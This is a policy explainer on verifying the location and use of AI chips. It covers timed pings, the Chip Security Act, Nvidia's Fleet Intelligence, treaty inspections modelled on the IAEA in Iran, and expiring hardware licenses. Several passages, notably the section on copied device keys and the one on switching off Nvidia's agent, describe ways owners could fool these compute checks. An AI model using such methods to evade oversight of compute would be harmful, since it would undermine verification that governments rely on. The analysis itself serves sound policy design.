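Researchers have achieved a median error of under 100 km with this kind of method, using 80 landmarks in Europe in one experiment and 450 in the United States in another. Even the larger errors may not matter for a chip in the middle of Malaysia, but IAPS expects the method to need many more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries, and perhaps secure satellite positioning.

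### A chip in Japan that might be in China

IAPS distinguishes between finding a chip that could be anywhere and confirming that a chip is not in a restricted country, two tasks that require different amounts of precision. The first still raises several unsolved problems. For the second, IAPS thinks location checks are probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Its case study on Japan and China uses real ping data to show how a regulator could test an owner's claim about where a chip is.

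The nearest part of China is roughly 1,100 km from Tokyo, so a landmark in Tokyo that gets an answer from a chip within 11 milliseconds can rule out China, because a signal through cable could not get there and back in that time. A chip elsewhere in Tokyo should pass easily. A chip in Sapporo, more than 800 km to the north, would need over 8 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. If its real connection takes 15 milliseconds, the test cannot distinguish it from a chip in China. Another landmark in Sapporo would solve the problem for that chip, but a new data center in Okinawa could have the same problem.

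A compliant chip can therefore fail the test just because its connection is slow or the nearest landmark is far away, so it would be absurd to shut down every chip that fails. The test is still useful because a fast reply clears a chip almost completely, at least if the key is still inside it. When a reply is slow, the regulator can investigate further with better-placed landmarks, network records or a visit. If fast replies clear even 40% of the chips in a region, inspectors have that many fewer to check.

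Reply timing matters less in a treaty between rival states than it does for export controls. If the host government disconnects its 10,000 chips and starts a forbidden training run without moving them, the landmarks will receive no replies to time, and the only warning will be the missed heartbeat. Timing helps if someone moves the chips to a hidden site and lets them keep answering, but a government planning a breakout would have no reason to do that.

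### Who pays for the pings, and who receives the alarm

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) compares the verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability of several ways to check where chips are. Timed pings did better than other positioning methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. Physical inspections were the only other method CSET found feasible enough to recommend. Its preferred system uses pings for all the chips, because they are cheaper and scale better, and sends inspectors to follow up the leads.

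CSET is a fairly cautious supporter of location checks. It expects them to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than IAPS's estimate that a purely software-based system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

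The gap may come from the number of servers. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A system that only had to rule out a few countries could use fewer, and a demonstration on H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers. Even the highest figure is small compared with the smuggling trade the servers are meant to disrupt. By the estimate that CAIS Action Fund cites, a smuggled chip is worth about $36,000 to $50,000, so $12.5 million would buy between 250 and 350 of them. Investigators' time and travel would be extra, and might well cost more than the servers.

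An alarm is also useless if whoever receives it has a reason to ignore it. Under the Chip Security Act as CAIS Action Fund describes it, companies would hold the location data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group presents this as a privacy protection, but it also complains that chip companies profit from every sale regardless of where the chip goes. CSET wants a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to keep track of where each chip should be and report when it is somewhere else, even if the chip has changed hands several times. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

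CSET's arrangement works better for investigating silence because a single body can see that chips belonging to five buyers stopped reporting in the same week. If five companies each monitored one buyer, each would see only a customer with what looked like a network problem. Two rival states could copy the arrangement, but they would need an operator that neither controls.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

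Eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton proposed the Senate version. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips, so that someone can reliably check whether the chips have been diverted.

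Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds about four options that would each be enough to count as such a mechanism under the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. They include timed pings and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose, so it could carry out the law without requiring any pings, and there would then be no heartbeats and no silence to investigate.

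Even the ping option may not provide a regular heartbeat. Newsroom America describes it as requiring a chip to signal its location when it comes online. A chip that reports only at startup is expected to be silent the rest of the time, so the verifier cannot tell a chip in use from a missing one. To make silence informative, Commerce would have to set a reporting schedule and decide how long a silence must last before it counts as credible evidence of diversion.

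The bill fits the second view in one respect, because it does not require chips to stop working. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Under that clause, a chip company could still build such a mechanism by choice or because another law required it. The clause is therefore weaker than the group's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms.

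Foster, who cosponsors the bill, plans to propose a separate law in the new year that would require licenses to run advanced chips, according to Newsroom America.

Commerce's deadlines under the Chip Security Act have moved from 180 days after enactment in the original bill to a year in the March 2026 version. Rehman suspects pressure from industry. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the bill to the annual defense bill. The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December, but it now has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

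### Whether anyone can build it

The chip industry has questioned the bill's feasibility from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, and other industry bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

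Foster gave a different account to *MIT Technology Review* in November. According to Newsroom America's summary, he said Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster has a stake in the claim, since his bill makes sense only if the technology works. But he has also designed computer chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed that the technology was readily available.

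CAIS Action Fund adds that Nvidia itself called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The group also complains that trade associations want proof that the system works at global scale before they will accept a law, while opposing the law that would deploy it at that scale.

Other critics doubt that the checks would achieve much even if they worked. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that owners can route pings through proxies or disable them "with relative ease", and that honest companies would spend their time reporting false positives. His point about proxies is weak against a timed ping, because a proxy adds delay. Owners can disable the pings, but the resulting silence is supposed to prompt an inspection. The false positives are a more serious problem, and how serious depends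 on how often honest companies' chips stop reporting.

Events have since favored Foster's view. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some of its customers to use software that estimates where their chips are. The association's word "untested" still partly applies if it refers to owners who are trying to cheat, because a system that works for cooperative customers has not yet been tried on smugglers.

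### Nvidia's software and its off switch

Nvidia announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service to help data center operators spot overheating, faults and wasted capacity. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. It can read data but cannot change how a chip works. Tom's Hardware points out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that Nvidia therefore could not switch off a chip even if the data showed that someone had smuggled it to China.

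The new requirement applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software now covers more than 100,000 data center chips and that its records feed into BIS audits. Smugglers may have moved more chips than that to China in 2024. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not say whether the requirement covers chips that customers have already installed.

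The software estimates a server's location from the server's readings and the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The travel time matters because the agent passes along whatever site label the operator gave it, according to *Inventory*, a page of Nvidia's manual for the software, so an operator could presumably label a server in Shenzhen "Kuala Lumpur".

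The service can also collect an attestation from each chip, daily or on demand, which is close to a heartbeat. However, Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older H100 can sign an attestation, but Fleet Intelligence does not use it, so H100 readings arrive without the chip's signature. Since the agent's code is public, a determined owner might be able to write a program that sends plausible readings for an H100 that is no longer in the building.

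Owners can switch the software off. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, another page of the manual, an administrator can stop the agent with one command. Another command, "unenroll", deletes the agent's credentials and reporting addresses, and the agent then sends nothing until someone enrolls it again. The manual suggests unenrolling when retiring a machine, switching to a different service or looking for a fault, and a smuggler could give any of these innocent reasons.

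The requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, and nothing in the chip enforces it. Customers may comply anyway if they need more chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US supplier with customers in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped get sales approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A customer that needs more chips has good reason to explain an outage quickly, but a shell company that has already received its last shipment does not. Its silence will be useful only if Nvidia or BIS follows it up while there is still something to find.

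### When a copied key keeps answering

The approach relies on a missing chip either going silent or replying slowly. An owner can avoid both by copying the device key to a cheap computer at the approved site before shipping the chip elsewhere. The computer's replies arrive on time because the ping measures the distance to the key, and a copy of the key is still there.

| What the owner does | What reaches the landmark servers |
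|---|---|
| Disconnects the chip and uses it on site | Nothing |
| Moves the chip abroad and lets it answer | Slow replies |
| Moves the chip abroad and leaves a computer behind to forward each nonce to it | Slow replies |
| Copies the key to a computer on site, then moves the chip abroad | Normal replies |

Forwarding fails because the nonce still has to travel to the chip and back, but copying succeeds because it removes the chip from the exchange. Distance limits, extra landmarks, shorter heartbeat intervals and rules for responding to a silent chip are all useless against copying.

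One answer is to make copying difficult. IAPS would store the credentials in a protected part of the hardware. It would also require that the ordinary processor beside the AI chip only pass on messages the chip has signed, with no ability to copy the key or sign anything itself. If software on that processor could read the key, one script might copy all 10,000 keys at a large site in an afternoon. Keeping the keys inside the chips means the owner has to attack each chip physically.

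Supporters of the bill rely heavily on that difference in effort. FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, from a think tank that backs the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that they would still deter smugglers, particularly at big data centers, where an owner would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is convincing for a smuggling ring but less so for a government, which can hire specialists, practice on spare chips and spend a year on the work. The verifier may not notice that work, because nothing goes silent while the specialists work through chips that are still under declared maintenance.

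Another answer is to recognize each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of a key, as Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. The fingerprint comes from small physical differences between individual chips, which an owner would find much harder to copy than a key. The paper's prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

A perfect score in a small test is encouraging but leaves room for errors that would matter at a large site. If a method confuses one pair of chips in 10,000, a test on 20 chips, which involves only 190 pairs, has a 98% chance of showing no errors. In a data center with 10,000 chips, the same method would confuse any given chip with about one other on average, and that other chip could answer for it after it was shipped away. The fingerprint must also be hard to imitate. Otherwise, an owner could measure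 a chip before shipping it away and program a computer to return the same readings, and the verifier could not tell that the chip was gone.

The remaining answer is to visit sites that have given no cause for suspicion. CSET would send inspectors to follow up leads, but a copied key produces none, so those inspectors would never visit the site. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and the Chip Security Act would accept periodic audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that an owner who knows the date can hide violations beforehand. An inspector who arrives unannounced can also use silence as a test, by asking the operator to disconnect one rack and checking which chips stop sending heartbeats. If a chip that is supposed to be in that rack keeps sending them, its key is somewhere else.

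## The case for relying on inspectors and cameras

Unannounced inspections can catch tricks that would not show up in a chip's messages, such as a copied device key. Some researchers would therefore keep inspectors and cameras at every large AI data center all the time and treat signals from the chips as an extra. They think a determined state could tamper with today's chips too easily for rivals to base a treaty on them.

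The most detailed versions of this view come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of AI far smarter than people. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Scher and three colleagues later wrote similar ones into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is one of the world's most capable governments, which has the chips in its own buildings and may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. They saw no sign that the H100 had undergone the rigorous testing it would need against such an opponent. In the draft treaty's commentary, Scher and his colleagues add that owners could refuse firmware updates.

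Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about chips. They describe six layers of checks, each of which could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. One layer is inside the chip, two use devices attached outside it, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They expect the chip's own features to leave the smallest margin of error in the long run, but think outside devices could be the best option for the insecure chips that already exist.

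### Fewer buildings, watched all the time

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so smaller groups pose little risk under these limits. States would have 120 days to find their chips, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips, and those with small clusters could use them remotely after the move.

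Taken together, the two MIRI documents suggest roughly this procedure for our 10,000-chip data center:

1. Inspectors count the chips and compare each one's identity with the register.
2. They aim cameras at the racks and put seals on equipment that nobody should need to open. A seal can't keep anyone out, but breaking it leaves a mark.
3. Inspectors and the site's own guards jointly watch the exits.
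4. An owner who wants to move chips gives at least 14 days' notice and waits for approval from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors may watch the transfer. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.
5. Meters record the site's electricity use, heat and network traffic.
6. Inspectors return to check a random sample of chips against the register.

The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for the exit checks by letting inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants. Those inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. An AI chip fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to search people as well as trucks.

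Electricity meters are too coarse to replace the cameras. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, our data center would draw about 13 megawatts, and removing 100 chips would reduce that by only 0.13 megawatts. An ordinary change in workload could hide the difference. Comparing expected with actual power use is harder if a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with other computers.

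### Checking 300 chips out of 10,000

Suppose someone has taken 100 of the 10,000 chips, or 1%. Each chip that an inspector looks for at random then has a 99% chance of being in place. If the inspector looks for 300,

P(at least one gap) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%.

Three hundred checks would also be enough at a site ten times as large, because the result depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips.

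Smaller thefts are harder to catch. If only 10 chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 have about a 26% chance of finding a gap, and they would need to check about 2,600 to reach 95%. But 10 chips provide little computing power. By the draft treaty's figures, 10 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10^24 operations, compared with almost four months for 100. An owner could instead take 10 chips from each of 100 sites, but inspectors who checked 300 chips at every site would almost certainly find a gap.

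An inspection has the same 26% chance of finding a gap if an honest operator has mislaid 10 chips or sent them for repair without telling anyone. One empty slot should therefore lead to a search and more checks before anyone makes an accusation.

Inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, once the operator can no longer rearrange the chips, and check more than serial numbers. Even a perfect count covers only the day of the visit, so Scher and Thiergart would add continuous monitoring if chips could leave and be used between visits.

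### When the cameras lose their connection

Some of these measures depend on a network and can fall silent just as chips can.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Does it need a live connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Count against the register | Missing or swapped chips on the day of the visit | No |
| Seals | That someone has opened a cabinet | No, but someone has to come and look |
| Resident inspectors | Most things a person can see | No, except to report |
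| Cameras | Chips or cables that someone adds, removes or changes | Only for live viewing |
| Power, heat and network meters | Large changes in activity | Only for live readings |
| Heartbeats | That something holding the device key is answering | Yes |

A camera can keep recording if someone cuts the site's cable, and the verifier can recover the missing hours when an inspector collects the recording. A chip that misses a day of heartbeats can answer the next one, but that answer doesn't show what the chip did during the missed day. The drawback of recordings is that nobody sees them until an inspector visits.

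Resident inspectors remove most of that delay. When all 10,000 chips stop reporting one night, an inspector in the building can find out within minutes whether the power is off, the network is down or the racks are empty. If the host government has seized the site, it will probably expel the inspector, which is much harder to blame on a technical fault than a loss of signal. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal a breach in itself.

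### Watching what the chips compute

A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack but not whether it is being used to answer users' questions or for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues' two outside layers check how the chips are being used. The first uses network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, so the verifier can compare the traffic with what the owner has declared. The second uses sensors that measure quantities such as power, from which the verifier estimates the total computing the site has done. The owner's declared jobs must add up to that total, and the verifier can rerun parts of them on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

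Engineers could add some versions of both to chips already in use, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

If states needed something soon, Scher and Thiergart would consider a cruder method. Technicians would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to users but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Inspectors could check the equipment without seeing the owner's code, and cameras would show whether anyone changed it. The limit on communication between groups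 would also keep working if the site lost its outside connection. However, it might block some lawful uses, such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication could defeat it.

If no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires owners to switch the chips off and requires continual checks that they stay off. A lack of reports doesn't show that chips are off, so inspectors would disconnect the main and backup power, watch the site's electricity use and perhaps check for heat with thermal cameras. To shut down only some of the chips, inspectors could have the owner remove those chips from their racks. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips stacked on a table, which visibly lack the cooling and cables they need to run.

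Electricity meters are more useful here than at a busy site, because 100 chips running in secret would add 130 kilowatts to a building that should be using very little. Other computers in the building would remove this advantage, and cutting all the power would also shut them down. The draft treaty therefore asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated hardware.

### Nuclear inspections and continuity of knowledge

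The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, already relies on inspectors and cameras. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations through measurements and surveillance. According to figures quoted in the draft treaty, the agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems. But cameras can cover only the places that inspectors know about, and an earlier, weaker system repeatedly missed facilities that states had not declared. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

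Inspectors at declared sites try to maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. If the first count was right and cameras and seals show that nobody has added or removed anything since, the count is still right. If the record has a gap, inspectors can recount what is there, but the new count can't show what someone made and took away during the gap.

Iran has tested this idea severely. Under a 2015 agreement, it accepted extra monitoring and limits on its nuclear program. It stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021 but let the IAEA's cameras keep recording for another 15 months, with the recordings under seal in Iran. The IAEA hoped to use them to recover the lost period if Iran returned to the agreement. But an incident in June 2021 at a workshop for centrifuge parts in Karaj damaged some equipment, and data was lost. Inspectors couldn't install new cameras there until December,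 and they couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between.

In June 2022, Iran had the IAEA remove all the equipment the agency had installed for the 2015 agreement, including 27 cameras. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) said inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment went back within three to four weeks. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, was asked whether any chance of reconstructing the record was gone. He answered, "I would say no, but very close to that" (The Iran Primer's *Part 3*).

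The equipment did not go back. By September, the IAEA said that recovery would require extra inspections, all of Iran's records for the period and a check of the sealed recordings. Even if all of that went well, the agency expected considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants, and in November 2022 the IAEA could report how many groups of centrifuges were running at Natanz. Satellite images showed that a heavy water plant was operating again after maintenance. But inspectors couldn't tell how much heavy water it had made, or how many centrifuges Iran had built since February 2021. They also couldn't rule out that activity at the declared sites had changed greatly since the cameras came down. The agency expected that establishing a new baseline would take a considerable time, and that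 the baseline would be less certain the longer it was delayed. IAEA (2025) concluded that the agency would never be able to recover the lost knowledge.

Access got much worse after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA also lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium Iran had declared at those sites, according to Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA (2026)). In November 2026, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites or to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated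 Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

The IAEA knew at once that it was losing its cameras in Iran in 2022, because Iran announced their removal in a letter. But nobody could make Iran restore the monitoring while the record was still recoverable.

### Where chips differ from uranium

After a similar gap at a data center, inspectors could re-establish some facts more easily than the IAEA could in Iran. A full count against the register would show whether all 10,000 chips were back in place, because each chip has its own identity and a data center doesn't make new ones. In Iran, the IAEA could only estimate how much uranium was still inside the machines, and workshops could make new centrifuges that no inspector had ever seen.

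Counting the chips would not show what they had done during the gap. Uranium leaves particles behind, and samples that inspectors took in Iran in April 2021 showed enrichment of up to 63%, slightly above the 60% that Iran was aiming for. Chips give off no radiation, and a training run leaves no such particles. Unless meters kept recording on site, inspectors would depend largely on the owner's logs. A stolen chip is also hard to find, because from a distance it looks like any other computer part.

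Chips can also be used immediately. A state that diverts lightly enriched uranium still has to enrich it further and build a weapon, whereas a state that expels inspectors from a data center can start a forbidden training run the same day. By the draft treaty's figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours if they worked together as efficiently as 16 do. The verifier of an AI treaty might therefore have about a day to restore monitoring, compared with the three to four weeks the IAEA had to get its cameras back before its task became much harder.

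### Access, cost and better chips

Supporters of on-chip signals object that inspectors would see too much. A data center may hold military secrets or AI models worth billions of dollars, and a foreign inspector could be a spy. The draft treaty would allow sensitive sites to rely more on automated equipment and admit fewer foreigners. Governments probably wouldn't sign without this, but it reduces physical inspection at the sites that rivals are likely to distrust most. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But he thinks states are currently less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI, because they give its risks a lower priority.

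Cost seems a weaker objection. The IAEA put the cost of its extra monitoring in Iran at €9.8 million a year, a few percent of what the chips in our one data center would cost at the draft treaty's prices. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Moving small clusters into declared facilities would add to the cost, especially if states had to build more space for them.

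Scher and Thiergart accept that political resistance to inspections is a major disadvantage. A host can also withdraw its consent years after giving it, as Iran did. Unlike cameras, expiring licenses would eventually stop the chips after the inspectors had gone, provided the owner couldn't defeat them.

Both sides expect better chips to reduce the need for inspectors. The draft treaty's commentary says verifiers could eventually monitor secure chips remotely, without gathering them in declared facilities. It adopts CNAS's estimate of two to five years to develop the necessary security and adds one to two years for retrofitting existing chips, provided states are already tracking them. As of November 2025, Scher and his colleagues knew of no significant progress since that estimate, so a treaty signed today would have to rely on inspectors for several years at least. Knowing where the chips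 are would make them easier to retrofit, which is a good reason to start with the register and the cameras.

States could also combine the approaches sooner. Scher and Thiergart doubt that firmware licenses on current chips could by themselves withstand a government's attack, but think the licenses might work if cameras were also used to detect tampering. An owner who wanted to open a chip and attack its license check would then have to do it in front of a camera.

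## The case against making chips depend on an outside authority

Cameras would make license checks harder to defeat, and any such improvement gives more power to whoever issues the licenses. Critics of licensing think no outside authority should have that power over another country's computers. They argue that the authority could use this power for coercion, that the licensing mechanism would attract attackers, and that customers would switch to chips without it.

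### Who objects, and to what

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected two months after CNAS and RAND published their licensing proposals. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* (2024), he pointed out that Americans were already worried that China might remotely disable cars on US roads or cranes in US ports. He expected other countries, including close US allies, to feel the same way about chips that the US government could shut down. He objected less to another RAND idea, which would restrict communication between chips and would not give anyone the power to refuse a license renewal.

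On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that the United States had allowed back onto the Chinese market about two weeks earlier. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for "tracking and location" features and statements by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for explanations and evidence under Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information. So a bill caused Nvidia trouble in China even though Congress had not passed it.

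Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). In August, David Reber Jr. set out the company's position in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He compared a kill switch to a remote control for your car's parking brake that the dealer keeps in case they decide you shouldn't be driving. He did not object to optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

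In December 2025, Nvidia said that neither it nor any "remote actor" could disable its chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. It later required some foreign customers to use its tracking software, giving up the principle that such software should be optional, but it has so far announced no way to switch off a chip.

### A fishing dispute and one license server

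Suppose States A and B have signed a treaty that requires expiring licenses on all AI chips, and State A runs the only license server. Our data center, with 10,000 chips in constant use, is in State B. The two states have a dispute over fishing rights, and State A stops issuing licenses for State B's chips but keeps issuing them for its own.

If a license lasts *L* days, no chip has a spare and the renewal dates are spread evenly, the share of chips still working after *t* days is

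1 − *t*/*L*.

With Petrie's example license of 6.8 days, about one chip stops every minute. A job that uses all 10,000 is interrupted almost at once.

| License | Half of State B's chips are off after | All are off after |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 days, no spares | 3.4 days | 6.8 days |
| 6.8 days, one full spare per chip | 10.2 days | 13.6 days |
| Three months, no spares | About six weeks | Three months |
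| Six months, no spares | Three months | Six months |

State B can't stop any of State A's chips. If the licenses count clock cycles, State B can make them last longer by slowing its own chips down, but the chips won't do any more work in total. It can also try to break the license checks, though a good design should resist this for more than a week. Otherwise, it must retaliate in some other way or give in on the dispute over fish.

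State A also wouldn't have to admit what it was doing. It could blame a server fault or claim to suspect a violation, and State B would have trouble proving otherwise.

Countries that buy American chips already depend on the United States for future shipments, which an export ban can stop. Expiring licenses would increase that dependence, because the US government could also disable chips that customers already own. Castro gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 chips and later sells them to a Chinese firm or rents computing power to the Chinese military. The US government could then make the chips useless by refusing further licenses. It could do the same to an Indian company that had broken no rules if the two countries were in a trade dispute.

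Foreign governments have some reason to worry about chips that depend on an outside authority. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the return of the H20 by saying the administration wanted China to remain "addicted" to American technology (Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*). Huang (2026) told a Senate committee on December 3 that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*). Licenses would make that dependence much easier to exploit, though neither man was talking about them.

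A short license leaves a cheater little time to finish a forbidden training run after a cutoff, but it leaves an innocent state just as little time to negotiate, because a chip stops whatever the reason for the missing license.

State B would probably see the danger before signing and ask to exempt the chips it most needs, starting with its military's. It could then use any exempt chip for forbidden work. The licensing proposals mostly concern data center chips, so their reach is narrower than Reber suggests by listing CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the things a kill switch might endanger. But a hospital could still lose a cloud service it relies on.

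### Giving more states a signature

Petrie and Aarne, who both helped develop the case for licensing, have also tried to solve this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. This "guarantee processor" can prove facts about what the chip has done and can be configured to block work that breaks a set of rules. The whole arrangement is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie's companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses who should control it.

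One answer to coercion is to divide the power to sign licenses among several states. If we add a State C (or a bloc of smaller countries voting together) to the fishing dispute, the outcome depends on how many signatures a license needs.

| Signatures a license needs | Who else can stop State B's chips | Whose chips State B can stop by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| State A's | State A | Nobody's |
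| That of the government where the chip is | Nobody | Only those on its own territory |
| Any one of the three states' | Nobody | Nobody's |
| Any two of the three | A and C together | Nobody's |
| All three | A alone or C alone | Everybody's |

The middle column also shows who could stop State B if it broke the treaty. If one signature from any of the three is enough, State B can always sign for itself, so no other state can blackmail it or stop it from cheating. If all three must sign, any state can enforce the treaty by refusing to sign, but it can also use the threat of refusal to blackmail the others. Requiring two signatures looks like the best compromise, since State A would have to persuade State C that fishing rights justify a shutdown. However, this gives State B little protection if State C depends on State A for security or trade.

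To limit abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a license signed by any one of several major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would require all of them to agree. This could work well against a smuggler, a terrorist group or a company that no signer supports. But it does not restrain the signers themselves, which are the states that matter most in a treaty between rival powers.

Aarne and Petrie also consider the opposite arrangement, a mutual veto in which each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing power. It would mainly give a state that is behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and they don't expect states to use it regularly. In the fishing dispute, State B could answer State A's shutdown with its own. But the state that relied less on AI would suffer less, and could use that advantage in other disputes.

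A narrower veto would cover only new kinds of frontier training runs, or large new deployments of existing models. State A could then delay State B's next model but couldn't switch off services already running. This meets the critics' objection better than any of the voting rules, but it is harder to build because the guarantee processor would have to recognize a frontier training run.

### When shared rules expire

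A flexHEG chip can also depend on the current version of the rules, which all chips share. A state that withholds a rule update normally hurts everyone, including itself, whereas withholding a license can hurt just one country.

Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme works like this:

1. A small group of major states or blocs, the approvers, must all sign each update to the firmware and rules.
2. The update has a limited lifetime, for example three months. A clock in the device keeps track of it.
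3. If nobody installs a valid replacement in time, the device locks down.
4. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Without the last step, any approver could shut down every chip in the world by refusing to sign. This would usually shut down its own chips too, which makes the threat less believable. But if State A has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, it can refuse to sign and keep computing while everyone else's chips stop. Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous.

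Extensions reduce the danger, though how much depends on who can grant them. If one approver's signature is enough, nobody can cause a shutdown by refusing to sign, but the others also can't force an approver to adopt stricter rules. Suppose all three states agree to ban a newly discovered type of dangerous training. State B signs the new rules in public but secretly extends the old ones and keeps using them in a hidden data center, where the chips can't detect that newer rules exist. The other states could ask for proof of which version every chip is running, but State B could say that some of its chips were lost in transit.

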